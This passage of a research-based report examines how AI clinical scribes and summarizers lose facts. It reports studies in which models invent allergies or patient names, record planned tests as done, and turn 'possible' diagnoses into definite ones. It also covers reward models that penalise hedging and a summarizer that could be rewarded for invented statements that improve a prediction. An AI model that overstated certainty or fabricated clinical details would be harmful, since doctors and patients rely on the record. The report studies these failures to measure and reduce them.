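| Prompted only | 29 | 4.08 | 3.83 | 4.05 | 3.23 |
| Fine-tuned on clinicians' text | 57 | 3.03 | 4.43 | 4.53 | 3.03 |
| Revised with the detector's help | 22 | 4.13 | 4.48 | 4.53 | 3.95 |
| Trained on detector-built pairs | 15 | 4.40 | 4.28 | 4.05 | 3.90 |

Fine-tuning on clinicians' text made the summaries more fluent and coherent but nearly doubled the number of hallucinations. The average of the four quality scores fell only slightly, from 3.79 to 3.75. The new errors were serious, with unsupported medical conditions rising from 8 to 15, procedures from 2 to 11 and medications from 1 to 8.

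This result concerns imitation, not preference tuning, and its likely cause is specific to imitation. Clinicians who write discharge instructions use information missing from the account of the stay that the model received. A model trained to imitate them may learn to include such details even when it has no source for them. Scribe vendors who train on clinicians' finished notes could face the same problem, because doctors add things that nobody said aloud.

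Training on the detector-built pairs cut hallucinations by about half, to 15. Unsupported statements fell from 21 to 7, while statements that contradicted the source stayed at 8. The detector seems to have mattered, because when the model revised its drafts without one, the summaries contained 31 hallucinations, slightly more than with no revision. In two smaller models, where a single clinician did the counting, hallucinations fell from 26 to 13 in one but only from 15 to 13 in the other.

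Kuthpadi Seethakantha and colleagues did not count omissions, and a model can avoid unsupported statements by saying less. They cite earlier work in which repeated revision removed important content. In their own study, the revision instructions told the model to add any missing clinically important information, and the relevance score rose from 3.23 to 3.90. Both details suggest that important content was not lost on a large scale, but neither shows how many facts each version left out.

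### Rewards for keeping the facts

Other researchers have tried to make the training signal reflect a summary's content. *SYNFAC-EDIT* (2024), by Mishra, Yao and colleagues, uses AI models to generate edits to clinical summaries, which then serve as preference data. Kuthpadi Seethakantha and colleagues point out that the method depends on a predefined list of error types and on outside models to make the edits.

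Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues (2025), a team at Oracle Health, dispense with preferences altogether in *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards*. GPT-4o first splits a consultation into short factual claims. It does the same for each draft note, then checks the two lists against the texts. Recall is the share of the consultation's claims that the note contains, so omissions lower it. Precision is the share of the note's claims that the consultation supports, so hallucinations lower it. The reward is ten times the harmonic mean of the two, known as F1:

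> reward = 10 × 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose that the consultation about the cough and fever contains ten clinical claims. The complete note includes them all and adds nothing, so its reward is 10. The smooth note includes five of them. It contains seven claims in total, and only the definite diagnosis of pneumonia lacks support. Its recall is 0.5, its precision is 6/7, and its reward is 6.3. Putting the allergy back would raise the reward to 7.1.

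The model writes three drafts for each consultation. Training makes a draft more likely if its reward is above the average of the three, and less likely if it is below. If the drafts are the smooth note, the smooth note plus allergy, and the complete note, their average reward is 7.8, so training would make only the complete note more likely.

Jhaveri and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B this way on about 800 dialogues. On ACI-Bench, which they did not use in training, recall rose from 65.2% to 69.7% and precision from 88.6% to 90.8%. Training can therefore reduce both omissions and hallucinations, at least by this measure. The gains are modest, and the tuned notes still lacked about 30% of the claims, though some of those may not have belonged in a note.

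The same tool supplied the rewards and measured the results, so part of the gain could come from fitting quirks in how the tool scores notes. As a separate check, the researchers had GPT-5 compare notes from before and after training. It found fewer omissions in the tuned notes, particularly in the patient's history and the plan, and chose them more often for both completeness and brevity.

Scoring precision as well as recall also gives some protection against invented vital signs like those in Dandapanthula and colleagues' experiment, since a made-up blood pressure would count as an unsupported claim. But the reward weights every claim equally, so restoring the penicillin allergy raises the score no more than restoring a trivial detail. Jhaveri and colleagues suggest that developers could reweight the claims to suit clinicians' preferences, including brevity and billing. That could bring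 back the original problem, whereas weighting claims by clinical risk would reward keeping the allergy.

Hadizadeh Moghaddam, Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues (2026) reward usefulness instead of coverage. In *RASPER*, a small model summarizes a patient's past discharge notes. A second model uses the summaries, along with the coded diagnoses, drugs and procedures, to make predictions such as whether the patient will return to the hospital and which drugs doctors will prescribe at the next visit. The summarizer gets a higher reward the further the prediction error falls below the lowest errors for the same patient earlier in training.

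On one large set of hospital records, the AUROC for predicting readmission was 0.691 using the full notes and 0.701 using summaries from a model trained only to imitate GPT-5.4 mini. Adding the reward to training raised the AUROC to 0.725. Training a model for a specific use can therefore make its summaries more informative for that use than training it to imitate good general summaries.

However, the summaries in this experiment go to another model, and the researchers did not check them for omissions or hallucinations. The summarizer would be rewarded for an invented statement that improved the prediction, but not for a true one that a doctor might need if it did not affect the prediction. Training on the medication task might teach the summarizer to keep a penicillin allergy, but probably not the instruction to call if the fever lasts another three days.

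## What happens to hedges and diagnostic uncertainty?

A summary can mention every diagnosis in its source and still mislead the next doctor if it drops the word "possible". The smooth note about the cough and fever did this when it changed "possible pneumonia" to "pneumonia". Researchers have measured how often language models make such changes in clinical text. Others have found that the reward models used in preference training tend to give lower scores to hedged answers. No experiment has yet connected the two findings.

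### What a clinical hedge tells the next reader

A hedge is a word or phrase that shows how confident the writer is in a statement. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, explain that clinical hedges convey how strong the evidence is and whether the patient needs more tests. A "possible" diagnosis may lead to another scan, while a definite one may lead straight to treatment. "Cannot exclude pulmonary embolism" means that a test did not settle whether the patient has a clot in the lung. "Rule out pulmonary embolism" is a request to check for one, while "ruled out" means that someone has checked and found none.

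Hedges also carry information about how likely a diagnosis is to be right. In *Diagnostic accuracy of clinical examination to identify life- and limb-threatening injuries*, clinicians recorded uncertainty about 571 of 1,517 serious injuries, with words such as "possibly" or a question mark. These diagnoses were wrong more often than the ones clinicians stated plainly or called likely. But hedging was associated with fewer missed injuries, so a reader who ignored every hedged diagnosis would overlook some real ones.

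In the United States, a hedge can determine which diagnosis enters the billing data. Atolagbe, Romano and colleagues (2024) explain in *Coding rules for uncertain and "ruled out" diagnoses in ICD-10 and ICD-11* that US hospitals code a diagnosis that is still "possible" at discharge as established, but outpatient clinics code only what is certain, such as the symptoms. There, the complete note about the cough and fever would produce codes for symptoms, and the smooth note a code for pneumonia. Under British rules, even replacing one hedge with a near-synonym can change the code, because coders may record a "probable" heart attack as a heart attack but record abdominal pain that is "likely appendicitis" as abdominal pain.

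Doctors often convey doubt without using a hedge, which adds to the difficulty for scribes. In *How and why do doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty*, doctors responding to fictional cases rarely told the patient outright that the working diagnosis might be wrong. They might instead mention another test or ask the patient to come back. The scribe then has to infer the doubt, and its note can lose it without omitting any word like "possible" from the transcript.

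### When removing a hedge helps

Some hedges are worth removing. Brady (2018), in *Radiology reporting*, calls consistently hedged reports "useless" and warns that radiologists who write them lose the respect of the doctors who read them. He cites a survey about the stock phrase "clinical correlation recommended", which means that the doctor should interpret the scan in light of the patient's condition. In the survey, 28% of clinicians and 26% of radiologists considered the phrase meaningless, hedging or an attempt to shift responsibility. Researchers are also vague about diagnostic uncertainty. The systematic review *Defining and Measuring Diagnostic Uncertainty in Medicine* covered 123 articles, none of which defined the term.

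Dropping a defensive stock phrase could therefore make a summary more useful without making it less faithful. But Brady also wants reports to indicate how confident the radiologist is. A radiologist can look at the image again before committing to a diagnosis, while a summarizer working from the written report has no new evidence to justify deleting "possible".

How much harm the deletion does may depend on the reader. Doctors often write diagnoses without a qualifier. In *The diagnostic certainty levels of junior clinicians*, 74% of the 420 hospital admission records that gave a single diagnosis expressed no uncertainty about it. An experienced colleague may read a plain diagnosis on admission as a working hypothesis.

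Lay readers seem more likely to take plain wording at face value. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) asked 25 people whether they would rely on an AI's answer to a hard trivia question after seeing only its opening words. They relied on plain openings such as "The answer is" nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on openings that expressed certainty. When the opening was hedged, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

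### Measuring what happens to "possible"

Du and colleagues built the most direct test of this problem from 1,200 clinical documents, 200 each of six types: assessments, hospital courses, discharge diagnoses, radiology findings, radiology impressions and pathology reports. Software extracted 9,184 pairs of a target, such as "pneumonia", and a cue to its status, such as "possible", and sorted them into five levels.

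| Level | Example of a cue | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Certain absent | "no evidence of" | 3,233 |
| Probable | "likely" | 2,147 |
| Possible | "cannot exclude" | 2,631 |
| Indeterminate | "unclear" | 467 |
| Not asserted, only to be checked | "rule out" | 706 |

Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b then wrote a short handoff summary of each document for the next clinician and a separate plain-language version for the patient. One prompt described only the task, while a guarded prompt also told the model to add nothing and not to turn uncertain statements into definite ones.

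For each pair, the researchers checked whether the target appeared in the output at all. If it did, they recorded what had happened to its level. "Possible pneumonia" could stay possible, become plain "pneumonia", move partway toward certainty as "probable pneumonia", or become more hedged. In the handoff summaries, the results were:

| Model and prompt | Targets kept | Kept targets still at the same level | Kept targets now definite | All targets kept at the same level |
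|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, plain | 55% | 43% | 42% | 24% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, guarded | 68% | 63% | 25% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, plain | 50% | 46% | 38% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, guarded | 62% | 63% | 24% | 39% |
| gpt-oss-120b, plain | 53% | 44% | 38% | 24% |
| gpt-oss-120b, guarded | 59% | 56% | 29% | 33% |

The last column is the product of the first two percentages. With the plain prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 kept 55% of the targets and left 43% of those at the right level, and 0.55 × 0.43 is about 0.24. Of every 100 targets in the source, about 24 appeared in the summary with their status intact, 23 became definite statements, and 45 were left out. Most of the remaining eight had shifted in some smaller way or fell outside the paper's categories. Many of the 45 may have been safe to leave out, since a handoff summary has to be short. The 23 definite statements are harder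 to defend, because the model included the condition but changed its status.

The versions for patients did worse, and patients are the readers least able to tell that something is wrong. With the plain prompt, only 34% to 39% of the kept targets stayed at the same level, and 43% to 45% became definite.

BERTScore, a common automatic measure of how similar two texts are, did not show any of this. It matches each word in one text to the word closest in meaning in the other. The outputs scored between 82% and 86% against their sources. "Possible pneumonia" and "pneumonia" differ by one word, so a long document can lose many hedges with little effect on the score. With the guarded prompt, the share of Gemini's kept targets at the right level rose by 17 points, but its BERTScore rose by less than two.

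The models probably understand the hedges they fail to preserve. Du and colleagues also showed Gemini short excerpts and asked it to classify the status of one target condition in each. It was right 78% of the time, and was best at recognizing absent conditions and worst at recognizing possible ones.

### How far to trust the two-in-five figure

Rule-based software produced the benchmark's labels. Two of the researchers checked 891 pairs and found that the software had extracted 82% correctly. The lists of cues are also inconsistent. In the main table, "suspicious for" signals a probable condition, but in the appendix it signals a possible one. Such errors blur neighboring levels of certainty, but they don't easily explain why so many cues disappeared.

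The treatment of absent conditions matters more. "No pneumonia" is a confident statement, not a hedge, yet such statements make up 35% of the pairs. Du and colleagues do not report the summarization results for each level, so the figures for actual hedges could be better or worse than the overall ones. For example, if Claude's summaries retained absent conditions as often as other targets and worded nine in ten of them correctly, the overall 43% would mean that only about 18% of actual hedges kept their level.

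The benchmark could also overcount definite claims. The paper explains how the researchers found targets in the summaries but not how they graded the wording around them. If they used the same cue lists, a summary that said "pneumonia was not seen" would match none of the nine listed phrases for absence and might count as a definite claim of pneumonia. It is therefore fair to report that about two in five became definite on this benchmark, but that figure is an uncertain estimate of how often summaries drop "possible".

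Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, used a different method and also found that models tend to make claims sound more certain. They had models reword sentences from chest X-ray reports, then asked GPT-5.4 mini which version sounded more certain. In a check on scientific sentences, GPT-5.4 mini agreed with the average human judgment more closely than a typical person did, although people agreed with one another only weakly. Five models changed the certainty of 24% to 38% of the X-ray sentences. Four of them raised certainty 1.5 to 3 times as often as they lowered it, while Llama 3.3 lowered it more often than it raised it.

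When the models reworded the full findings section of a report, only 2% to 5% of sentences changed in certainty. This rate isn't directly comparable with Du and colleagues' result, which looks far more severe, because the denominators differ. Most sentences in these reports are plain descriptions with no hedge to lose. If one sentence in six was hedged and only hedged sentences changed, an overall rate of 3% would mean that 18% of hedged sentences changed. The tasks also differ, since these models were rewording the reports rather than condensing them for a handoff.

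Many of the shifts that Belem and colleagues counted were slight. When models rewrote scientific findings as news, 44% to 75% of the outputs changed in certainty, but only 4% to 16% changed clearly. Small shifts can still add up when software repeatedly rewrites its own text. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of an X-ray sentence in 20% of cases after one paraphrase and in 40% after five. In one chain, "there could be tiny pleural effusions" became effusions that "may be present" and then "are present". This has many chances to happen in a medical record if a visit note feeds a chart summary and the chart summary feeds a discharge summary.

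Using a larger model doesn't reliably help. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 27% of the X-ray sentences, compared with 29% for the much smaller Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.4 changed 19%, more than the smaller GPT-5.4 mini at 11%. Du and colleagues tested only smaller, general-purpose models without clinical tuning, so their exact rates may not hold for commercial scribes. Scribes can also record a plan as a completed action, a related error that neither study measured.

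### Asking the model to preserve uncertainty

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to keep the source's degree of certainty. In Du and colleagues' handoff summaries, the guarded prompt raised the share of kept targets that stayed at their original level of certainty from 43–46% to 56–63%, and cut the share that became definite to 24–29%. Such a prompt is easy for a vendor to add, but even with it, more than a third of the kept targets changed level.

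It is also unclear which instruction caused the difference. The guarded prompt told the models to preserve the level of detail as well, and they kept more targets. Longer summaries have more room for hedges, but Du and colleagues do not report summary length.

Belem and colleagues added the instructions one at a time to separate their effects, though they tested only scientific text. Telling models to preserve the meaning and not to hallucinate reduced the number of shifts in certainty, but the remaining shifts still tended toward greater certainty. Adding an instruction to preserve the degree of certainty roughly balanced increases and decreases, but about 40% of the outputs still differed from their sources. Doctors read one patient's note at a time, so errors like these would matter in clinical summaries even if they balanced out on average.

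A general request for accuracy can make summaries more likely to overgeneralize. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected 4,900 summaries from ten models and checked them for conclusions broader than the original's, such as a result about the patients in one trial restated as a claim about patients in general. When the prompt told models not to introduce inaccuracies, the odds of a broader conclusion were nearly double those with a simple request for a summary.

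The two studies of scientific text also conflict on temperature, the setting that controls how much a model's output varies. At a temperature of zero, Peters and Chin-Yee found far fewer broad conclusions, but Belem and colleagues found more shifts in certainty. The studies measured different outcomes in different models, so a vendor would have to test the setting on its own notes.

### Evidence that preference training penalizes hedges

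Zhou, Hwang and colleagues searched preference-training data for the source of models' overconfidence. They examined four public collections of paired texts, one of which consists of summaries. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the texts that raters preferred and 5.02% of those they rejected. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in the rejected texts. The raters therefore had a small bias against hedging but didn't favor emphatic language.

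A reward model trained on these collections had a much stronger bias. Its average score for the opening of an answer was 4.03 if the opening was plain, 0.82 if it stressed certainty, and −1.86 if it hedged. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 means that a plain opening should beat a hedged one 99.7% of the time. In the human data, hedged texts won only 9% less often than plain ones. The comparison is rough, because the researchers scored bare openings such as "I think it's" without an answer attached. Still, it suggests that a reward model can greatly exaggerate a mild human preference before summarizer training begins.

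Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, gave reward models two copies of the same complete answer, one with a high confidence score added and the other with a low one. The reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the high-confidence copy, whether the answer was good or bad. Models also reported high confidence more often after preference training than before it.

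These experiments used older models, but the bias has persisted in newer ones. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, the one that Zhou, Hwang and colleagues had studied and four newer ones. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged. When the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. The researchers reduced the bias by removing the pattern of internal activity that distinguished hedged answers from direct ones, with little effect on the models' general accuracy.

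It is therefore plausible that preference training makes clinical summaries sound more certain than their sources. But the hedges in these experiments, such as "I'm not entirely sure", express the model's own uncertainty about an answer, whereas "possible pneumonia" in a summary reports the doctor's. A user may reasonably prefer an assistant that can answer without the first kind of hedge. A reward model that can see the source might learn to reward faithful hedges while still penalizing unhelpful ones, but none of these studies tested that.

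Du and colleagues' benchmark cannot settle the matter either, because they tested three finished models and had no versions from before preference tuning to compare them with. Belem and colleagues mention preference training as one possible cause but state that existing studies do not establish it.

### Could compression alone explain it?

A summarizer has to save words, and hedges are easy to cut because a sentence still makes sense without them. If this is why summaries lose hedges, any system that shortens text would make it sound more certain, whatever its raters preferred.

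Compression seems to be part of the reason outputs sound more certain than their sources. Belem and colleagues found that this was more likely in shorter outputs. But certainty also shifted in outputs within one word of the original length. In news rewriting, several models raised it in roughly 45% to 55% of these cases. Models often used a firmer verb while keeping the length the same. News writing differs from clinical notes, so the size of this effect may not carry over.

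Peters and Chin-Yee compared models' summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries of the same articles that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' conclusions were not significantly broader than those of the articles, but the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. A writer can therefore shorten a text without overstating it. Overgeneralizing isn't quite the same as dropping a hedge, though, and many of the broadened claims still contained words like "may".

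Peters and Chin-Yee conjecture that human raters may have rewarded confident, widely applicable answers. However, the Claude models they tested did not broaden conclusions significantly, although Anthropic also trains its models on preferences. If preference training contributes to this broadening, its effect must depend on what the raters reward and what else the developer trains for.

During initial training, models may also have learned to state claims more firmly than their sources do. Journalists often strip hedges from scientific findings, and clinicians sometimes record a tentative diagnosis as a firm one. A model that imitates such writing would do the same without any preference tuning. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare summaries of the same length from a model before and after preference tuning, and count the hedges that remain.

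Even if preference training is a cause, developers could use the same kind of training to correct the problem. Leng and colleagues retrained a reward model to prefer high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. Models trained with it reported confidence that better matched their accuracy, and they answered about as well as before. Developers could similarly train models for clinical notes on pairs of drafts that differ only in a word such as "possible", always preferring the draft that matches the source.

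## How faithful are deployed scribes and summarizers?

Most experiments on preference training used research models, so they cannot show how faithful commercial products are. Several teams have audited those products by comparing notes with the consultations they record. All the teams found missing or wrong facts, but the reported rates range from under 2% to over 90%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what the auditors counted and how strictly they judged it.

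### Scribes and clinicians given the same recordings

The largest comparison of products on identical visits comes from the US Veterans Health Administration. Ashok Reddy, Karin Nelson and their colleagues published it in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in April 2026. They gave recordings of five standardized primary care visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians, who included physicians, pharmacists and nurse care managers. According to the University of Washington, 30 raters then scored the notes on ten qualities, using a version of the PDQI-9, without knowing who wrote them. The clinicians' notes scored higher in all five cases, sometimes by a wide margin.

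TechTarget reports that the test conditions included background noise, speech muffled by face masks, and non-native English speakers. All of these occur in clinics, but they test speech recognition as much as summarizing. The clinicians wrote their notes from recordings rather than between appointments, so the notes may have been better than the ones they write on a busy day. The outcome was a quality score, which ranks the notes but doesn't measure how many important facts each one lost.

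### Errors that doctors found in their own drafts

The audit closest to ordinary practice is a pilot at the University of California, Davis, described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*. In July and August 2024, 31 volunteer physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes. They answered a short survey about 356 of the drafts, usually on the day of the visit, and rated how much harm each error could do if uncorrected. A rating of 4 or 5 out of 5 meant a serious or imminent risk.

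| Type of error | Drafts with the error | Drafts where the doctor saw a serious risk |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 7 (2.0%) |
| Hallucination | 41 (11.5%) | 9 (2.5%) |
| Something said in the visit but wrongly included or attributed | 33 (9.3%) | 5 (1.4%) |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 (0.6%) |
| Any of these | 114 (32.0%) | 19 (5.3%) |

If the 5.3% rate held for all 7,545 notes, about 400 drafts in two months would have contained a potentially serious error. This estimate is rough because the volunteers were early adopters and most rated fewer drafts than the hospital asked them to.

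Omissions were more common than hallucinations, but the doctors considered a smaller share of them serious (11%, against 22% of hallucinations). The serious omissions included a CT scan that the doctor had discussed and a patient's report of weight loss and fatigue. The numbers are small, and a doctor who remembers the visit may underestimate how much a colleague would need the missing fact.

The survey defined an omission as information that the doctor would have included in a note written without AI, so the 18% depends on clinician preference. A missing detail that nobody needs would count as an omission if the doctor likes to record it, but a missing allergy would not count if the doctor had forgotten it by the evening.

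### Errors counted against a list of facts

Checking notes against a list of facts drawn up in advance makes error counts less dependent on memory. Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025) used such lists for 14 simulated visits in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*. They played the recordings to four commercial scribes and a free one, then checked each note for the key facts two clinical experts had identified. On average, 26.3% of the facts were missing or wrong, and omissions made up 76.3% of the errors. Two clinicians judged that about three errors per note could cause moderate or severe harm.

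| Scribe | Average length (words) | Key facts missing or wrong | Key facts missing | PDQI-9 score (9 to 45) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 446 | 16.7% | 13.3% | 35.0 |
| B | 491 | 23.2% | 17.9% | 38.4 |
| C | 516 | 22.1% | 17.3% | 39.4 |
| D | 495 | 23.3% | 18.7% | 35.5 |
| E (free) | 271 | 46.1% | 34.1% | 32.3 |

Scribe E wrote the shortest notes, lost the most facts and got the lowest PDQI-9 quality score, so the scores did reflect a very large loss of facts. They were a poor guide to accuracy among the other four scribes. Scribe A had the fewest errors but the lowest score of the four, and scribe C scored significantly higher than A without being more accurate. A hospital choosing by PDQI-9 score would have bought C, while one counting key facts would have leaned toward A, although A's lead in accuracy over the other commercial scribes could be due to chance.

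Thirteen errors could have caused severe harm or death, and nine of them involved omissions. Two scribes left out a pregnant patient's aspirin allergy. The one error that the clinicians considered potentially fatal made a firm decision sound tentative, so a check only for overconfident wording would have missed it. A doctor had decided to admit a patient with pneumonia and sepsis immediately and start a specific antibiotic. In scribe E's note, admission was something to consider, and antibiotics would start only if tests confirmed an infection.

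All five scribes got the same 35.8% of the key facts right, and all five missed or garbled another 4.3%. For the remaining 60%, some scribes got the fact right and others did not. Most of the losses were therefore avoidable, since at least one other scribe had captured the same fact from the same recording.

In Biro and colleagues' audit of two commercial scribes, reviewers recorded 127 errors in 44 drafts, or about 2.9 per draft, compared with 16.4 per note in Anderson and colleagues' study. The studies covered different visits and products, and they also counted errors differently. Biro's residents reported the errors they noticed in notes of visits they had just acted out, while Anderson's graders worked through a list of roughly 60 facts per visit. A grader with a list has to record every gap, including ones that a reader would pass over.

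### Shares of errors, notes and sentences

Omissions made up 83% of the errors for one of Biro's scribes and 54% for the other. These percentages don't show how often either scribe omitted something. If a vendor eliminated every hallucination and changed nothing else, omissions would make up a larger share of errors, even though the notes had improved.

A rate per sentence looks much lower. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), 50 doctors annotated 12,999 sentences from notes written by language models. They found that 1.47% of the note sentences contained hallucinations and that the notes omitted 3.45% of the transcript sentences. Even these two figures have different denominators, because an omitted fact has no sentence in the note. The researchers list the London company Tortus AI as their address, and Fox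 and colleagues class the study as vendor-affiliated work.

Small error rates per sentence can add up to large rates per note. If each sentence in a 30-sentence note has an independent 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, the chance that the note contains at least one is 1 − 0.9853³⁰, or about 36%. Under the same assumption of independence, an omission rate of 3.45% per transcript sentence would mean that 97% of notes from 100-sentence transcripts left something out. In practice errors tend to cluster in difficult consultations, so the true shares would be lower.

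The published figures for omissions alone vary widely with the unit:

| Unit | Audit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of errors | Biro and colleagues, two scribes | 83% and 54% |
| Share of errors | Anderson and colleagues, five scribes | 76.3% |
| Share of errors | Fox and colleagues, three scribes | 23.1% |
| Share of key facts | Anderson and colleagues, five scribes | about 20% |
| Share of notes | UC Davis pilot, one scribe | 18.0% |
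| Share of notes | Fox and colleagues, three scribes | 15.4% |
| Share of transcript sentences | Asgari and colleagues | 3.45% |

### One note in three

Fox and colleagues published the most detailed audit, *One note in three*, in August 2026. The lead author is affiliated with Composo, an AI evaluation company. The researchers ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, labelled A, B and C. Fifty-seven were mock British primary care consultations, 45 were simulated American visits, and the team wrote the other 40. Scribes B and C received replayed audio. Scribe A received transcripts and wrote two notes for each, using different templates. The scribes produced 565 notes in total.

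Claude Opus 5 searched every note 12 times, 11 times for a specific kind of error and once for anything else. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then tried to refute the 5,898 candidates that seemed important enough, with instructions to reject a candidate if there was any defensible reason to. A third model settled disagreements. The panel upheld 618 findings, and 177 notes (31.3%) had at least one. The share was 21.3% for scribe A, 40.4% for B and 42.3% for C, but the researchers warn against ranking the products because the consultations reached them in different ways. Several searches could report the same error, so the 618 findings represent about 265 distinct errors by one method of grouping.

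None of the scribes had access to a patient record. When the recording didn't make a patient's name or sex clear, they often invented it, and one note named the patient "Gemzar", a chemotherapy drug. They also turned phrases such as "yesterday" into specific dates. A scribe connected to a hospital's records would usually know the patient's name and the date of the visit. Without these two kinds of error, the share of notes with a verified failure falls to 24.8%.

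Many of the remaining failures resemble those in the smooth note about the cough and fever:

| Failure | Findings | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing allergies and medications | 111, all three scribes | The doctor asked about allergies and the patient answered, but the note has a prescription and no allergy status |
| Missing diagnosis | 53, scribe A only | The doctor told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis; the note contains the advice but no diagnosis |
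| Patient's account written as an examination | 42, scribes B and C | A note of a telephone consultation lists examination findings |
| Planned tests recorded as done | 32, all three scribes | An ECG that the patient still had to book appears as one performed that day |
| Options recorded as orders | 14, scribes A and C | A choice between two antibiotics became two prescriptions |
| Urgent warnings turned into routine follow-up | 10, all three scribes | Sudden weight gain was a reason to make contact urgently, but the note attaches it to a routine appointment |

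The 111 findings in the first row include lost allergies, wrong drugs or doses, and invented details. A patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer when asked about allergies, and scribe B recorded a definite allergy to aspirin, which could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack. The missing diagnoses came from a single product, but Anderson and colleagues also saw scribes fail to write a coherent assessment after the doctor had stated the suspected diagnosis aloud.

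Recording a planned test as done, or an option as an order, presents a plan or a possibility as a fact. Under Fox and colleagues' written rubric, 44 of the 46 findings of this kind could plausibly change a patient's care. A doctor who reads that a patient has had an ECG may look for the result, but may also assume that someone else has dealt with it.

Two clinicians checked samples of the findings against the notes and transcripts. One of the researchers, a physician, upheld 20 of 21, and an independent clinician upheld 12 of 12. Their samples also included 13 candidates the panel had rejected, and they judged all 13 to be real errors. This suggests the panel rejected many real errors, so 31.3% may be too low. It could also mean that clinicians tend to say yes when asked whether a possible error is real, as these two dismissed only one item out of 46.

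The consultations were not live clinical visits, and no clinicians wrote notes for comparison. The rate also depends on the mix of cases, since 43.4% of notes from the mock British consultations had a verified failure, compared with 28.3% for the American ones. Notes from the scenarios that the researchers wrote had a lower rate than either, even though most of those scenarios contained planted traps, so the overall rate is not an artifact of the traps.

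### How the review standard changes the rate

Fox and colleagues also measured how much their result depended on the instructions to the reviewer. They had Claude Opus 5 review 1,295 of the candidate errors, from 115 notes, a second time, changing only the instruction. The model upheld 9.3% of them when told to reject any candidate it could defensibly refute, and 79.0% when told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record. The share of notes with at least one error rose from about a quarter to nearly all.

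The choice of model also mattered, but less. With the strict instruction, GPT-5.5 alone flagged 54.8% of the notes, about twice as many as Claude Opus 5. The experiment doesn't show which standard is right. A hospital deciding whether a scribe is dangerous might prefer the strict one, while a doctor deciding whether a note is ready to sign might prefer the lenient one.

Vendors have found similar effects in their own products. Fox and colleagues cite one vendor's research team that cut the share of notes flagged for hallucination from 35.2% to 9.1% by treating reasonable clinical inferences as supported. Another vendor reported that an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of its notes, while clinicians working unaided found them in 6.2%. Clinicians also disagree about what counts as an error. When ten of them judged whether flagged errors were genuine, their agreement was only 0.24 on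 a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A strict standard doesn't reduce all kinds of error equally. Fox and colleagues' panel upheld these shares of the candidates from four of its searches:

| Kind of candidate error | Candidates | Upheld |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose or measurement | 115 | 32.2% |
| Fabricated content | 395 | 24.6% |
| Omission | 1,284 | 6.1% |
| Plan or possibility written as done or definite | 552 | 4.5% |

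A reviewer can settle a dispute about a dose by checking the transcript. To uphold a reported omission as an error, the reviewer must also decide that the fact belonged in the note, and there is usually a defensible reason for leaving it out. The audit therefore probably undercounts omissions and certainty shifts more than it does hallucinations. If omissions had been upheld as often as fabrications, they would have been the largest class of error, as they were in the audits by human reviewers.

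Fox and colleagues' panel also rejected an omission if the missing fact appeared anywhere else in the note, which explained ten of the 40 rejected omissions they examined. By this rule, a penicillin allergy mentioned in the middle of the patient's history counts as recorded even if the allergy section is blank, though a hurried doctor who looks only at that section would miss it.

Fox and colleagues reported omissions in 15.4% of notes, and the Davis doctors reported them in 18.0%. Their methods differ so much that the similarity could be a coincidence. But both counts were conservative, so one note in six is a reasonable low estimate for notes like these, though it shouldn't be taken as a typical rate for all scribes.

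According to Fox and colleagues, NHS England's guidance requires any organization that adopts a scribe to obtain the supplier's rate of errors and omissions, but sets no standard for counting them. A supplier could therefore report a low rate by choosing a reviewer who counts few things as errors. To compare two scribes fairly, a hospital would need the same reviewers to apply the same instructions to notes from the same consultations.

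### Fewer audits of chart and discharge summaries

Auditors have paid less attention to products that summarize existing records. In a scoping review of 30 studies on medical summarization, cited in *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, only two studies tested a system on data from outside the institutions that developed it, and only one analyzed risks to patients. Reported hallucination rates ranged from 1.47% to 61.6%. The lower figure equals Asgari and colleagues' rate per sentence, so different denominators may again explain part of the range.

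*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 100 emergency visits. The models could write accurate summaries, but they also hallucinated and left out clinically relevant information. The average error had a low potential for harm. Both models are now old, and the study did not test a product in use. The Stanford discharge-summary pilot is more relevant to current practice, but the doctors who reported omissions there had looked after the patients. The reader of a chart summary may never have met the patient, so an audit would have to check the summary against the full record.

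### What else could explain the losses

These audits show that scribes lose facts, but not that preference tuning caused the losses. The auditors tested finished products with no pre-tuning versions for comparison, and they didn't know how the vendors had trained the products. Several of the errors also have more obvious explanations.

Speech recognition is one source of error. Anderson and colleagues found an average of 13.9 errors per transcript that could have affected the note, and about a fifth of them did. Many of the medication errors seemed to start as speech recognition errors. Preference tuning probably doesn't cause misheard drug names, but it could affect whether the note marks a name as uncertain.

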